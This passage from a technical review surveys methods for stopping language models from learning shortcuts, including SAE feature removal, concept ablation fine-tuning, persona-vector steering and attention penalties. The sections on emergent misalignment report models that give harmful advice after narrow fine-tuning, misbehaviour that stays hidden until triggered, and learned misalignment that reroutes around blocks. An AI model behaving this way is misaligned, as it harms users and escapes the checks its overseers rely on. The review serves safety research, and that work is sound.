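where each *A* is accuracy on the intended task and A_balanced comes from a classifier trained directly for that task. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 in Pythia-70M but only 0.30 in Gemma-2-2B. Retraining raises both to about 1. The benchmark has no retraining step, so it omits the step that helped Gemma most.

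For most designs, SAEs with more features scored worse. Karvonen and colleagues think feature splitting may be the cause. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size and scored best in Gemma-2-2B. They had no such advantage in the smaller Pythia-160M.

These rankings may be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested Spurious Correlation Removal on artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), where the true features are known. With ten features removed, 11 of 35 trained SAEs outscored an SAE built from the exact true features. With 500 removed, the scores correlated at −0.64 with how well the SAEs recovered the true directions. Chanin recommends against using this score to compare SAEs, though some of SAEBench's other measures were more reliable.

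The scores still measure how much accuracy an edit recovers. For a widely used SAE in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin found an average score of 0.17 after removing ten features and 0.35 after removing 500. Automatic removal without retraining therefore achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) also found only modest benefits. The researchers trained classifiers on eight SAE features each, then had a language model rank the features by relevance and discarded the lowest-ranked ones. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On shifted test data, keeping only the top feature raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while a third task seemed to need all eight features. Both gains were much smaller than the drops in AUC that the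 shift caused.

A relevant feature can itself be a shortcut, and removing other features cannot fix that. The best feature for detecting mentions of a living room had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded mainly to the English phrase.

SAEs helped Kantamneni and colleagues notice a shortcut in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. But they could find the same shortcut by running an ordinary linear classifier on other text and checking which tokens it responded to most.

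The learned features may also matter less than they seem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed random. When classifiers could use five features, the partly random versions were only 3–8% worse. Marks and colleagues' test with random features does not address this, because they picked those features at random from a trained SAE.

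### When a shortcut and a valid rule use the same feature

Gender is a shortcut for telling nurses from professors, but it is real evidence that someone is a nun. If a classifier uses one "female" feature for both decisions, setting that feature to zero removes the shortcut but also removes evidence for identifying nuns.

Holstege and colleagues measured a similar conflict in language models that continue sentences such as "The plumber wanted that". The word "plumber" suggests a man only by stereotype, while "waitress" refers to a woman by definition. The researchers gave each profession a stereotype score and a factual score, then estimated the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

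| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

LEACE nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes but also weakened the influence of facts, especially in Llama 3. SPLICE did less damage to the influence of facts, though in Llama 2 it made that influence stronger than it was originally. SPLICE also needs separate scores for stereotype and fact, which SHIFT's training data would not provide.

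With SAE features, a developer could try a narrower edit. In a linear classifier, feature *i* adds f_i (v_i · w_c) to the score of profession *c*, where w_c is that profession's weight vector. Deleting this term for "nurse" but keeping it for "nun" would let the classifier still use the feature where it is relevant. SHIFT removes the whole feature, which does little harm when the classifier only has to separate nurses from professors.

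If gender is relevant to the same answer in some biographies and misleading in others, deleting one term won't work either. The model would need another component that detects when gender is relevant, much as BERT needs its role check to detect when word overlap is misleading.

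## Can an unwanted concept be blocked while a model is being fine-tuned?

SHIFT removes features from a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. A developer could instead block the shortcut's concept during fine-tuning, so that the model has to fit the training data in some other way. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, CAFT. It is meant for cases where developers can't fix the problem with better training data, such as when they have no examples on which the shortcut fails.

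### Projecting a concept out of the activations

CAFT has three steps:

1. Find directions in activation space that might represent unwanted concepts.
2. Have a person, or another language model, read the texts that score highest and lowest on each direction and select the directions that represent something unwanted.
3. Fine-tune the original model while projecting the selected directions out of its activations.

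For the first step, Casademunt and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They applied PCA to the differences between the activations of an ordinarily fine-tuned model and the original model, so the leading components show what fine-tuning changed. Both methods need only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts.

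If the columns of *V* are the selected directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, the projection replaces an activation vector *x* with

x′ = x − VVᵀx

If a single direction v = (0.6, 0.8) represents the concept and an activation is x = (2, 1), the amount of the concept in x is v · x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of the concept, since v · x′ = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The next layer therefore gets the same input however active the concept was.

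The projection also applies to the gradients that training sends back to earlier layers. A gradient of (3, 4), which points exactly along *v*, becomes (0, 0), so earlier layers get no signal through this point to strengthen the concept.

Casademunt and colleagues remove the projection after training and run the finished model normally, whereas SHIFT keeps its features switched off. A model fine-tuned with CAFT can still represent gender and use it as it did before. If CAFT works, fine-tuning has not taught the model to use gender for the new task.

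This could fail in several ways. While the projection is on, the loss does not depend on the blocked component at that layer, so weight changes made for other reasons can shift it freely. Later layers will read the shifted value once the projection is removed. Later layers can also write the concept back into the residual stream if nothing blocks it there. Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that the model may get around the projection, or may learn a different unwanted rule that nobody thought to block.

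### Two multiple-choice tasks

Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on two tasks in which a misleading cue predicted every training answer. The test questions reversed the cue, so a model that relied on it would score near 0%.

In the gender task, the model had to complete a sentence with the pronoun that fit grammatically and ignore a correlation between gender and profession. In the double multiple-choice task, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sports and grammar, and two sets of answers. The model had to learn which question to answer and which to ignore.

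With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the wrong rule in the gender task and in most versions of the other task. When the researchers blocked directions for gender and profession in the gender task, and for individual question topics in the other, accuracy on the reversed questions rose in some cases from near 0% to near 100%. Autoencoder features worked better than principal components in these experiments.

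An earlier workshop version of the work, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), used only autoencoder features. It reports that blocking them eliminated the gender cue completely and succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of the double task.

One of the failures involved a question about subject-verb agreement and a question about pronouns. Casademunt and colleagues found it difficult to isolate features for either of these related grammatical concepts. CAFT requires the unwanted concept to have its own direction, but the model may use many of the same mechanisms to answer both questions, in which case blocking one topic would also damage the other.

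### Emergent misalignment

The third task comes from a 2025 discovery by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in response to an everyday question. Broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow harmful task is known as emergent misalignment.

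The insecure code alone does not explain the broad misbehaviour, which did not appear when the same code was presented as educational material, as Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. Model size does not explain it either, since *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. That paper also produced it by training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, and rank 1 makes those matrices as small as possible.

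"Behave harmfully everywhere" is a shortcut in this setting because it fits the training data but leads to bad answers outside it. The intended rule is to write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before.

Casademunt and colleagues found directions that responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets, and blocked them while training on the insecure code. Blocking principal components cut the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. According to the paper's abstract, the overall reduction was tenfold, with no loss of performance on the training task. Blocking autoencoder features helped less.

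CAFT might have reduced misalignment just by making the models learn less. To check this, the researchers trained other models on fewer examples of insecure code. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than those models when both were equally good at writing insecure code. Blocking random directions or the highest-ranked ones reduced misalignment less than blocking the ones a person had selected.

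### Why the general solution is easier to learn

In research on emergent misalignment, the "general solution" is to be harmful everywhere and the "narrow solution" is to be harmful only on the training task. The names can be confusing because the general solution is the shortcut in this case.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn either general or narrow misalignment, and that each has its own linear representation. Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converged on the same direction for general misalignment. An earlier research update by Turner and Soligo, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they obtained the narrow solution.

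They trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Mixing in good advice on other topics did not produce a useful narrow solution. They succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine:

loss = prediction error on bad medical advice + β · KL(fine-tuned model, original model)

The KL term compares the two models' predicted probabilities on questions from other fields, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

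| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The two solutions are therefore separable in this case, but training strongly favours the general one. Turner and Soligo scaled the learned parameters up and down and measured the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, and usually did so with smaller parameters. They also tested stability by mixing noise into the parameters *x*:

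x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here *y* is random noise perpendicular to *x*, and ε sets how much of it to mix in. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level. Removing the KL penalty and continuing training from the narrow solution made the model revert to general misalignment.

Being harmful everywhere gives a lower loss on medical questions than being harmful only on those questions. One explanation, from the discussion below the update, is that the narrow solution has to detect whether a question is medical, and its loss is high when it gets this wrong. Suppose the general solution assigns every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.50, for a loss of −ln 0.50 = 0.69. The narrow solution assigns 0.52 when it recognizes a medical question, but only 0.01 in the 2% of cases where it does not. Its average loss is then higher, at 0.98 × 0.65 + 0.02 × 4.61 = 0.73. But another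 participant objected that models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and Turner and Soligo had not yet tested the explanation.

Their experiments also show that a model can give no misaligned answers in testing and still have learned the general solution, but too weakly to affect its answers. With a weaker KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned parameters. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that common remedies can leave the misbehaviour in place but hidden until a prompt contains certain cues.

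Emergent misalignment may also be less robust than these results suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

### Adding the unwanted direction instead of removing it

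Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite of CAFT. It adds the unwanted direction to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The direction is a persona vector, meaning one that represents a character trait. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compute one for "evil" by having the model answer the same questions under an "evil" prompt and a "helpful" prompt:

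v = average activation under the evil prompt − average activation under the helpful prompt

During training, they replace the activation *h* at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

A simplified example shows how adding and removing a direction can both prevent learning. Let *t* be the amount of the trait that the model's own weights produce, starting at 1, and suppose the training data are easiest to predict when the total amount is 3. The loss is then

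L = ½(t + α − 3)²

and gradient descent pushes *t* in proportion to 3 − t − α:

| Training | Push on *t* at the start |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (α = 0) | +2 |
| Steering with α = 2 | 0 |
| Steering with α = 5 | −3 |
| Projecting the direction out | 0 |

With α = 2, the added vector already supplies as much of the trait as the data require, so the push on *t* is zero. With α = 5, it supplies too much, and training lowers *t* to −2 to compensate. Removing the vector afterwards leaves the model with less of the trait than it had originally. Under projection, the push is also zero, but because *t* no longer affects the loss.

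In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model on "evil" answers and measured the cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which training pushed the activations. The cosine was +0.012 without steering and −0.021 with steering. After training, with the vector removed, the steered model's activations contained less of the trait than the original model's. Its answers scored 33 out of 100 for evil, compared with 92 after training without steering. Stronger steering lowered the score to 3.

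They then edited the gradient directly, without adding anything to the activations. These runs were shorter than the main ones:

| Gradient along the "evil" direction | Evil score after training |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 90.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 |
| Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 |
| Forced to strengthen the trait | 96.1 |

Removing this part of the gradient made almost no difference, but the experiment left the direction in the activations, where later layers could still use it. CAFT removes the direction from both the activations and the gradients. Grant and colleagues did not test CAFT, so their result doesn't show that it fails.

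The reversal doesn't fully explain how steering works. When Grant and colleagues steered the model and also removed the gradient along the "evil" direction, steering still gave some protection, but less. A large reversal also doesn't guarantee success. A vector for hallucination shifted the gradient strongly but lowered the trait score only from 99 to 86.

### What steering costs

Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets and measured the percentage of misaligned answers on general questions and on the training task. They wanted the model to learn the narrow task without the broad misbehaviour, so a good method should lower only the percentage on general questions.

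| Dataset | General, ordinary training | General, steering | Training task, ordinary training | Training task, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Steering reduced general misalignment by 96.6% on average. It had almost no effect on whether the model learned to write insecure code, as in the separate layout, but it prevented much of the learning of the three kinds of bad advice. Giving bad legal advice, unlike writing insecure code, may depend on the same "evil" direction as broad misbehaviour. Each figure comes from a single run.

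Some of the loss may not come from shared components. Grant and colleagues wrote all the evil training answers in capital letters to test whether steering would still let the model learn this harmless habit. Ordinary training produced 99.4% capitals, while steering at their usual strength produced 50.8%. Stronger steering protected better against the trait but also blocked the capitals.

Kaczér and colleagues found no such drawback when they fine-tuned the model on two harmless tasks, algebra with redefined symbols and questions in Faroese. Steering raised the Faroese score from 41.6% to 48.8%. But it prevented any improvement in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the model generates its own answers and learns from a reward. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without steering, stayed at 66.0% with weak steering, and fell to 38.3% with strong steering. One possible reason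 is that the vector distorts the answers the model learns from, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning those answers come from a fixed dataset.

### How a blocked concept can return

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, blocked misalignment with a penalty instead of a projection. They looked for autoencoder features that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made a misaligned model behave better when weakened. They selected 20 in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some features rise as a model becomes misaligned, and for each of these they added a penalty to the loss:

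penalty = max(0, f − f_original)²

For features that fall, the penalty applies to decreases. The model can therefore keep using each feature as much as before, and is penalized only for changes in the harmful direction.

In ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of the model's answers to general questions became misaligned. A moderate penalty on 20 features reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment in other fields. Averaged over six kinds of harmful training data, a penalty between these two strengths cut misalignment by 93%, reduced performance on the training task by about 4%, and raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing random features did not reduce misalignment in this way.

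Those results come from one pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after layer 20, so it did not depend on later layers learning to work around the block. When they replaced layer 20's activations with the original model's while the misaligned model was writing its answers, the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore already present in layer 20, despite the penalty.

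A new search found other features in that layer that could also control misalignment. Repeating the training with both sets blocked kept misalignment lower. The model had apparently rerouted the concept through directions the first set did not cover.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw misalignment return in a similar way with a method that removes one direction from the weight updates. They found the direction by comparing activations from misaligned and aligned answers. After one pass through the insecure code, 0.6% of answers to general questions were misaligned, but after two passes 3.3% were. The share of insecure code on the training task also rose between the two passes, from 78.8% to 93.6%. So a block that looks effective early on may only have delayed the shortcut, along with some of the intended learning.

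Rerouting can also be useful. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) projects out the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests so that it develops new, independent ones. CAFT uses the same projection but is intended to keep a replacement from forming. Whether one forms probably depends on whether the training data reward the blocked concept itself or something the model can learn without it.

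### When the task needs the concept

Blocking can also remove information the task requires. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tested this in ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, by blocking equal numbers of two kinds of autoencoder feature during fine-tuning. Blocking features for artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking features related to mortality made them worse.

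The same conflict would arise if a developer blocked gender while fine-tuning a classifier to identify both nurses and nuns. Restoring the gender direction afterwards would not help, because the classifier would never have learned to use it to identify nuns.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore argue that training should remove the new correlation and leave the concept available. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the direction of the largest change in each weight matrix. If the unwanted concept is consistent across the examples and the intended task is varied, this direction should mostly represent the unwanted concept. They then start again from the original model and edit every gradient *G*:

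G ← G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ

The unit vectors *u* and *v* describe the output and input sides of that change. The edit stops training from adding to the change but does not alter the model's existing weights. GRASP also needs no labels or human interpretation, though its assumptions may not hold for a simple task.

They compared GRASP with figures for CAFT on insecure code:

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Insecure code on the training task (%) |
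|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, autoencoder features | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

The CAFT figures appear to come from the original experiments, so the table is only a rough comparison. A fairer test took the directions that GRASP had found and projected them out of the activations during training, as CAFT does. On bad medical advice, this lowered general misalignment from 2.7% to 1.3%, while GRASP lowered it to 0.5%. But the projection also raised the model's score for giving the kind of bad advice it was trained on from 2.28 to 2.85 out of 5, while GRASP left it at 2.28.

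GRASP did better on both measures when the researchers trained a model on financial advice from Reddit, mostly from right-leaning posts. The estimated probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics was 0.34 before training and 0.47 after ordinary training. Projecting the directions out of the activations lowered this only to 0.46, while GRASP lowered it to 0.40. GRASP also preserved more of the substance of the financial advice, although all the trained models scored well below the original model on this measure.

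### Comparisons across many tasks

Most of these experiments test whether a model learns one narrow task without a broad side effect, so a method could do well by suppressing all generalization. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore used training data with two traits that both generalize, one wanted and one unwanted. In one case, the model was trained on French text that gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. The goal was for it to answer in French on every topic without becoming misaligned.

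Across nine such tests in five families of models, CAFT gave a worse balance on average than preventative steering. Both did worse than at least one version of a new method that attaches an adapter carrying the unwanted trait during training and then discards it. But results varied a lot between tests, and the averages had large uncertainty. Riché and colleagues also modified CAFT. They found its directions using a model trained only on the unwanted trait, and had a language model select them instead of a person.

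The KL penalty performed worst overall, even though it had produced Turner and Soligo's narrow solution. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) had also found that a simple KL penalty outperformed more sophisticated methods. The results probably differ because the tests measure different things. Penalizing every change outside the training task works well when all such changes are unwanted, but it also discourages wanted ones, such as answering in French on new topics.

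## Can a penalty on attention heads change what a model learns?

CAFT blocks a direction in a model's activations. Researchers can also target attention heads by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows when the heads attend to particular words. The heads stay active, and the model can keep attending to those words if doing so lowers the ordinary loss by more than the penalty adds.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested such a penalty in detail. They pretrained BERT from scratch on books and Wikipedia, training it to fill in words missing from a text. During training, some heads come to specialize in grammar. For example, one may link verbs to their objects and another nouns to their adjectives.

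In ordinary training, these heads appear abruptly at about 20,000 steps, just as the loss begins to fall steeply. Soon afterwards, the model improves sharply on BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

The order of events suggests that the heads make the grammatical ability possible, but across 25 BERT models with different random seeds, the strength of the grammatical pattern did not correlate with BLiMP scores. Ablating heads in a finished model can't show whether the model needed them in order to learn, so Chen and colleagues changed the training itself.

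### The penalty on grammatical neighbours

They trained BERT to minimize

L = L_MLM + λ Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ D(i)} γ(i, j)

where L_MLM is the ordinary error on the missing words and D(i) is the set of words that depend directly on word *i* in the sentence's grammar. The term γ measures how strongly any head links two such words:

γ(i, j) = max_h α_ij + max_h α_ji

Here α_ij is head *h*'s attention from word *i* to word *j*, and each maximum runs over all heads in all layers. A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative λ promotes it.

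In the sentence "Birds build nests", both "birds" and "nests" depend on "build". Suppose the strongest attention from "build" to "birds" is 0.6 and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3, so γ is 0.9 for this pair. If γ is also 0.9 for "build" and "nests", the sum is 1.8, and with λ = 0.001 the penalty adds 0.0018 to the loss. This is small, but Chen and colleagues trained on passages of 512 tokens, and a passage with 400 such pairs would add 0.36 to an ordinary loss of around 2. Moving the pattern to a different head doesn't avoid the penalty, because γ is calculated from whichever head has the strongest link.

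The table gives averages over three seeds. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI. Lower is better for the loss, and higher is better for the other two.

| Grammatical attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
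| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Permanently suppressing these heads damaged the model's grammar, so they seem to be necessary for it. With longer training, the suppressed model almost caught up on GLUE but not on BLiMP, so GLUE scores alone would barely show the damage at 300,000 steps. MNLI accuracy similarly failed to show the damage when Bhaskar and colleagues removed BERT's word-matching heads.

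Promoting the pattern did not help either. It gave the model an early advantage, but by 100,000 steps the loss was far worse than in ordinary training and BLiMP scores were no better. Grammatical heads are necessary for good grammar, but forcing the model to attend more to grammatical neighbours leaves less attention for everything else.

### A rival strategy and the effect of timing

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the grammatical heads, a different drop in the loss began at around step 6,000, well before the heads would normally appear. The suppressed model briefly outperformed both the ordinary model and the one with promoted heads. It had apparently learned another way to predict missing words, which the grammatical heads usually inhibit.

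This rival strategy seems to use the wider context. Chen and colleagues hid one word in text fragments of various lengths and measured the probability the model assigned to it. The suppressed model improved first on the longest fragments and later on shorter ones. It also attended less to the nearest words. Such a model might predict "nests" because the passage mentions eggs and feathers, without working out what the birds built. This description is tentative because the paper is inconsistent about how concentrated the suppressed model's attention was.

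Chen and colleagues then suppressed the grammatical heads for different lengths of time before setting λ to zero. The outcome depended on whether the rival strategy had already begun to form:

- If they stopped the penalty at 3,000 steps, before the rival strategy appeared, the grammatical heads formed sooner and more strongly than usual.
- If they stopped it while the rival strategy was forming, the models were the worst of all on loss, GLUE and BLiMP.
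- If they stopped it later, the models did less badly, but the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came.

The models that spent longer under the penalty also had less time to recover by step 100,000. But the pattern was the same when Chen and colleagues compared each model 50,000 steps after its penalty ended.

They suggest that a model is unusually fragile while it is learning a new strategy, so a sudden change in the loss then can push its weights in a bad direction. They did not test this explanation separately. It is also unclear how the rival strategy keeps the grammatical heads from forming later. The heads would still have been useful, because the models without them had a higher loss than the ordinary model. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found that their character-labelling network never learned to use the context once its stored-label strategy had fully formed.

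The benefit of brief suppression was small and temporary. At 100,000 steps, only the improvement in loss was statistically significant, and that comparison favoured brief suppression because Chen and colleagues had chosen to stop suppression at 3,000 steps by comparing losses at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps, none of the differences from ordinary training was significant. The briefly suppressed models still made somewhat different predictions, but not better ones, so the main effect was to speed up training.

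These experiments show that one attention pattern can compete with a useful strategy and also be a prerequisite for another. Chen and colleagues regard the early grammatical heads as an example of simplicity bias, but suppressing them for too long leaves the model without grammatical ability. A developer therefore can't conclude that removing a pattern would improve a model just because the pattern interferes with a better strategy. Both strategies help on new text, so neither is strictly a shortcut. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the penalty affects shortcuts such as word overlap.

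### A penalty on copying heads

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, reused the grammatical penalty to study how well language models predict human reading times. People tend to spend longer on a word that is hard to predict. Researchers measure this with the word's surprisal, which is −log P(word | preceding text), where a language model supplies the probability. They then compare two statistical models of reading times:

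ΔLL = LL(word length, frequency and surprisal) − LL(word length and frequency)

LL is the log-likelihood of the reading times, so a higher ΔLL means that the language model's surprisals predict human reading times better. As a language model trains, ΔLL rises and then levels off or falls, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Aoyama and Wilcox found that, on three of four reading datasets, ΔLL peaked at about the time grammatical heads and induction heads appeared.

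They first ablated individual heads to test whether a head's specialization correlated with its effect on ΔLL. Across 200 combinations of model, checkpoint, reading data and type of head, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. If the heads harm the fit to human reading, they may do so by changing what the model learns next, which ablation can't undo.

Aoyama and Wilcox therefore trained two-layer versions of GPT-2 with penalties from the start. One was the grammatical penalty, and the other was a new penalty on copying:

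L = L_CLM + λ Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ PM(i)} α_ij

L_CLM is the ordinary next-token prediction error, and PM(i) contains the positions an induction head would copy from. In the sequence "k m q k", for example, the penalty raises the loss when the second "k" attends to "m". Because it is hard to say which words in natural text count as repeats, Aoyama and Wilcox computed the penalty on separate sequences of random tokens that repeat several times.

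By the end of training, the grammatical penalty tended to improve the fit to reading times on all four datasets and at both strengths tested (λ = 0.001 and 0.01). On one dataset, the fit kept improving under the stronger penalty but declined in ordinary training. The copying penalty had mixed effects. It worsened the fit on one dataset at both strengths and on another at the weaker strength. Many of the penalized models still became less humanlike late in training.

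Both penalties reduced language ability. The grammatical penalty lowered BLiMP scores, and the stronger version lowered them more. The copying penalty made the models benefit less from a long context, measured by how much better they predicted tokens around the 500th position than around the 50th. In these experiments, the models became more humanlike partly by losing abilities a developer would normally want to keep, so a better fit to human reading times is not the same as better generalization.

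### Copying without the usual pattern

A penalty can also remove an attention pattern without removing the behaviour it normally produces. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models need induction heads before they can learn other tasks from examples in a prompt. To prevent copying, they tried penalizing the average strength of the induction pattern across all heads.

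When they computed the penalty on random repeated sequences, the model stopped showing the pattern on those sequences but still copied in natural text. This casts some doubt on the copying penalty that Aoyama and Wilcox used, because they also applied it to random sequences and then checked for the pattern on similar ones. But their models gained less from long contexts in natural text, which suggests the penalty had some effect outside the random sequences.

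Şahin and colleagues then computed the penalty on the training text itself. The pattern weakened in both natural text and random sequences, but the model could still repeat random sequences because it had learned to attend one position away from the usual one. In "k m q k", for example, a head might attend to "q" instead of "m". This can work because an earlier head may already have copied information about "m" into the residual stream at "q".

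Resetting the induction heads to random weights whenever they became too strong also failed. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. The model still learned to copy as long as the training data rewarded copying.

Removing the reward for copying did work. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters and ignored its loss on every token that it could predict by copying from an earlier repeated pair, which was 31.7% of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens barely changed the accuracy, which was 93.5%.

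The model still learned other tasks from examples, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5% at the end of training, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1%, while the ordinary model scored 15.1%. Copying was evidently a shortcut on some of these tasks, and the model could learn them without it.

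A fall in the penalized attention pattern is therefore not enough to show that a penalty worked. The evidence for the grammatical penalty is stronger because BLiMP scores fell along with the pattern. This penalty may be harder to evade because it covers every grammatical link in both directions and always applies to the strongest head.

### Penalties aimed at a known shortcut

Few attention penalties from 2025 and 2026 target a shortcut that researchers had already identified, and those that do generally don't single out individual heads. The clearest recent example, *CAT* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), penalizes the average attention over all heads and layers, because the researchers found it difficult to tell which heads matter for a task.

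In their main test, a language model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from a list of attributes. In one example, body weight affects the risk and clothing size doesn't, but the two numbers rise and fall together in the training data. The test data break this link. During fine-tuning, Han and colleagues add the penalty

Σ_i max(0, α − C_i / N_i)

where C_i is the average attention to the words that should determine the next token and N_i is the average attention to the other words. The penalty is zero once the relevant words receive at least α times as much attention as the rest. Its weight shrinks with each pass through the data, so it acts mainly at the start of fine-tuning.

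The out-of-distribution accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, shows how uneven the benefit was:

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small set | 86.25 | 89.00 |
| Medium set | 64.50 | 90.50 |
| Large set | 88.25 | 89.25 |
| Harder task | 49.60 | 58.50 |

The largest gain comes from the medium set, where ordinary fine-tuning did unusually badly. Across all the models and tasks in this test, the penalty raised accuracy by an average of 7.56 points out of distribution and 3.95 points in distribution. Han and colleagues also found that increasing α improved accuracy at first but then lowered it, apparently because the penalty disrupted attention patterns the model had learned in pretraining.

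An older method does choose particular heads. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, fine-tuned BERT on sentence entailment and trained three heads in its last layer to attend to the words that people had used when explaining the right answer. They picked the heads by supervising each one in turn and seeing which helped most. The loss was

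L = L_NLI + (λ/H) Σ_h Σ_i (a_hi − d_i)²

where H is the number of supervised heads, a_hi is the attention that head *h* pays to word *i*, and d_i is the target. HANS accuracy rose only from 56.8% to 58.4%, averaged over 25 seeds, and the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In-distribution accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.2%.

The small gain on HANS is unsurprising, because two sentences with swapped roles contain the same words. Directing a head to the important words gives the model no information about how they relate to each other.

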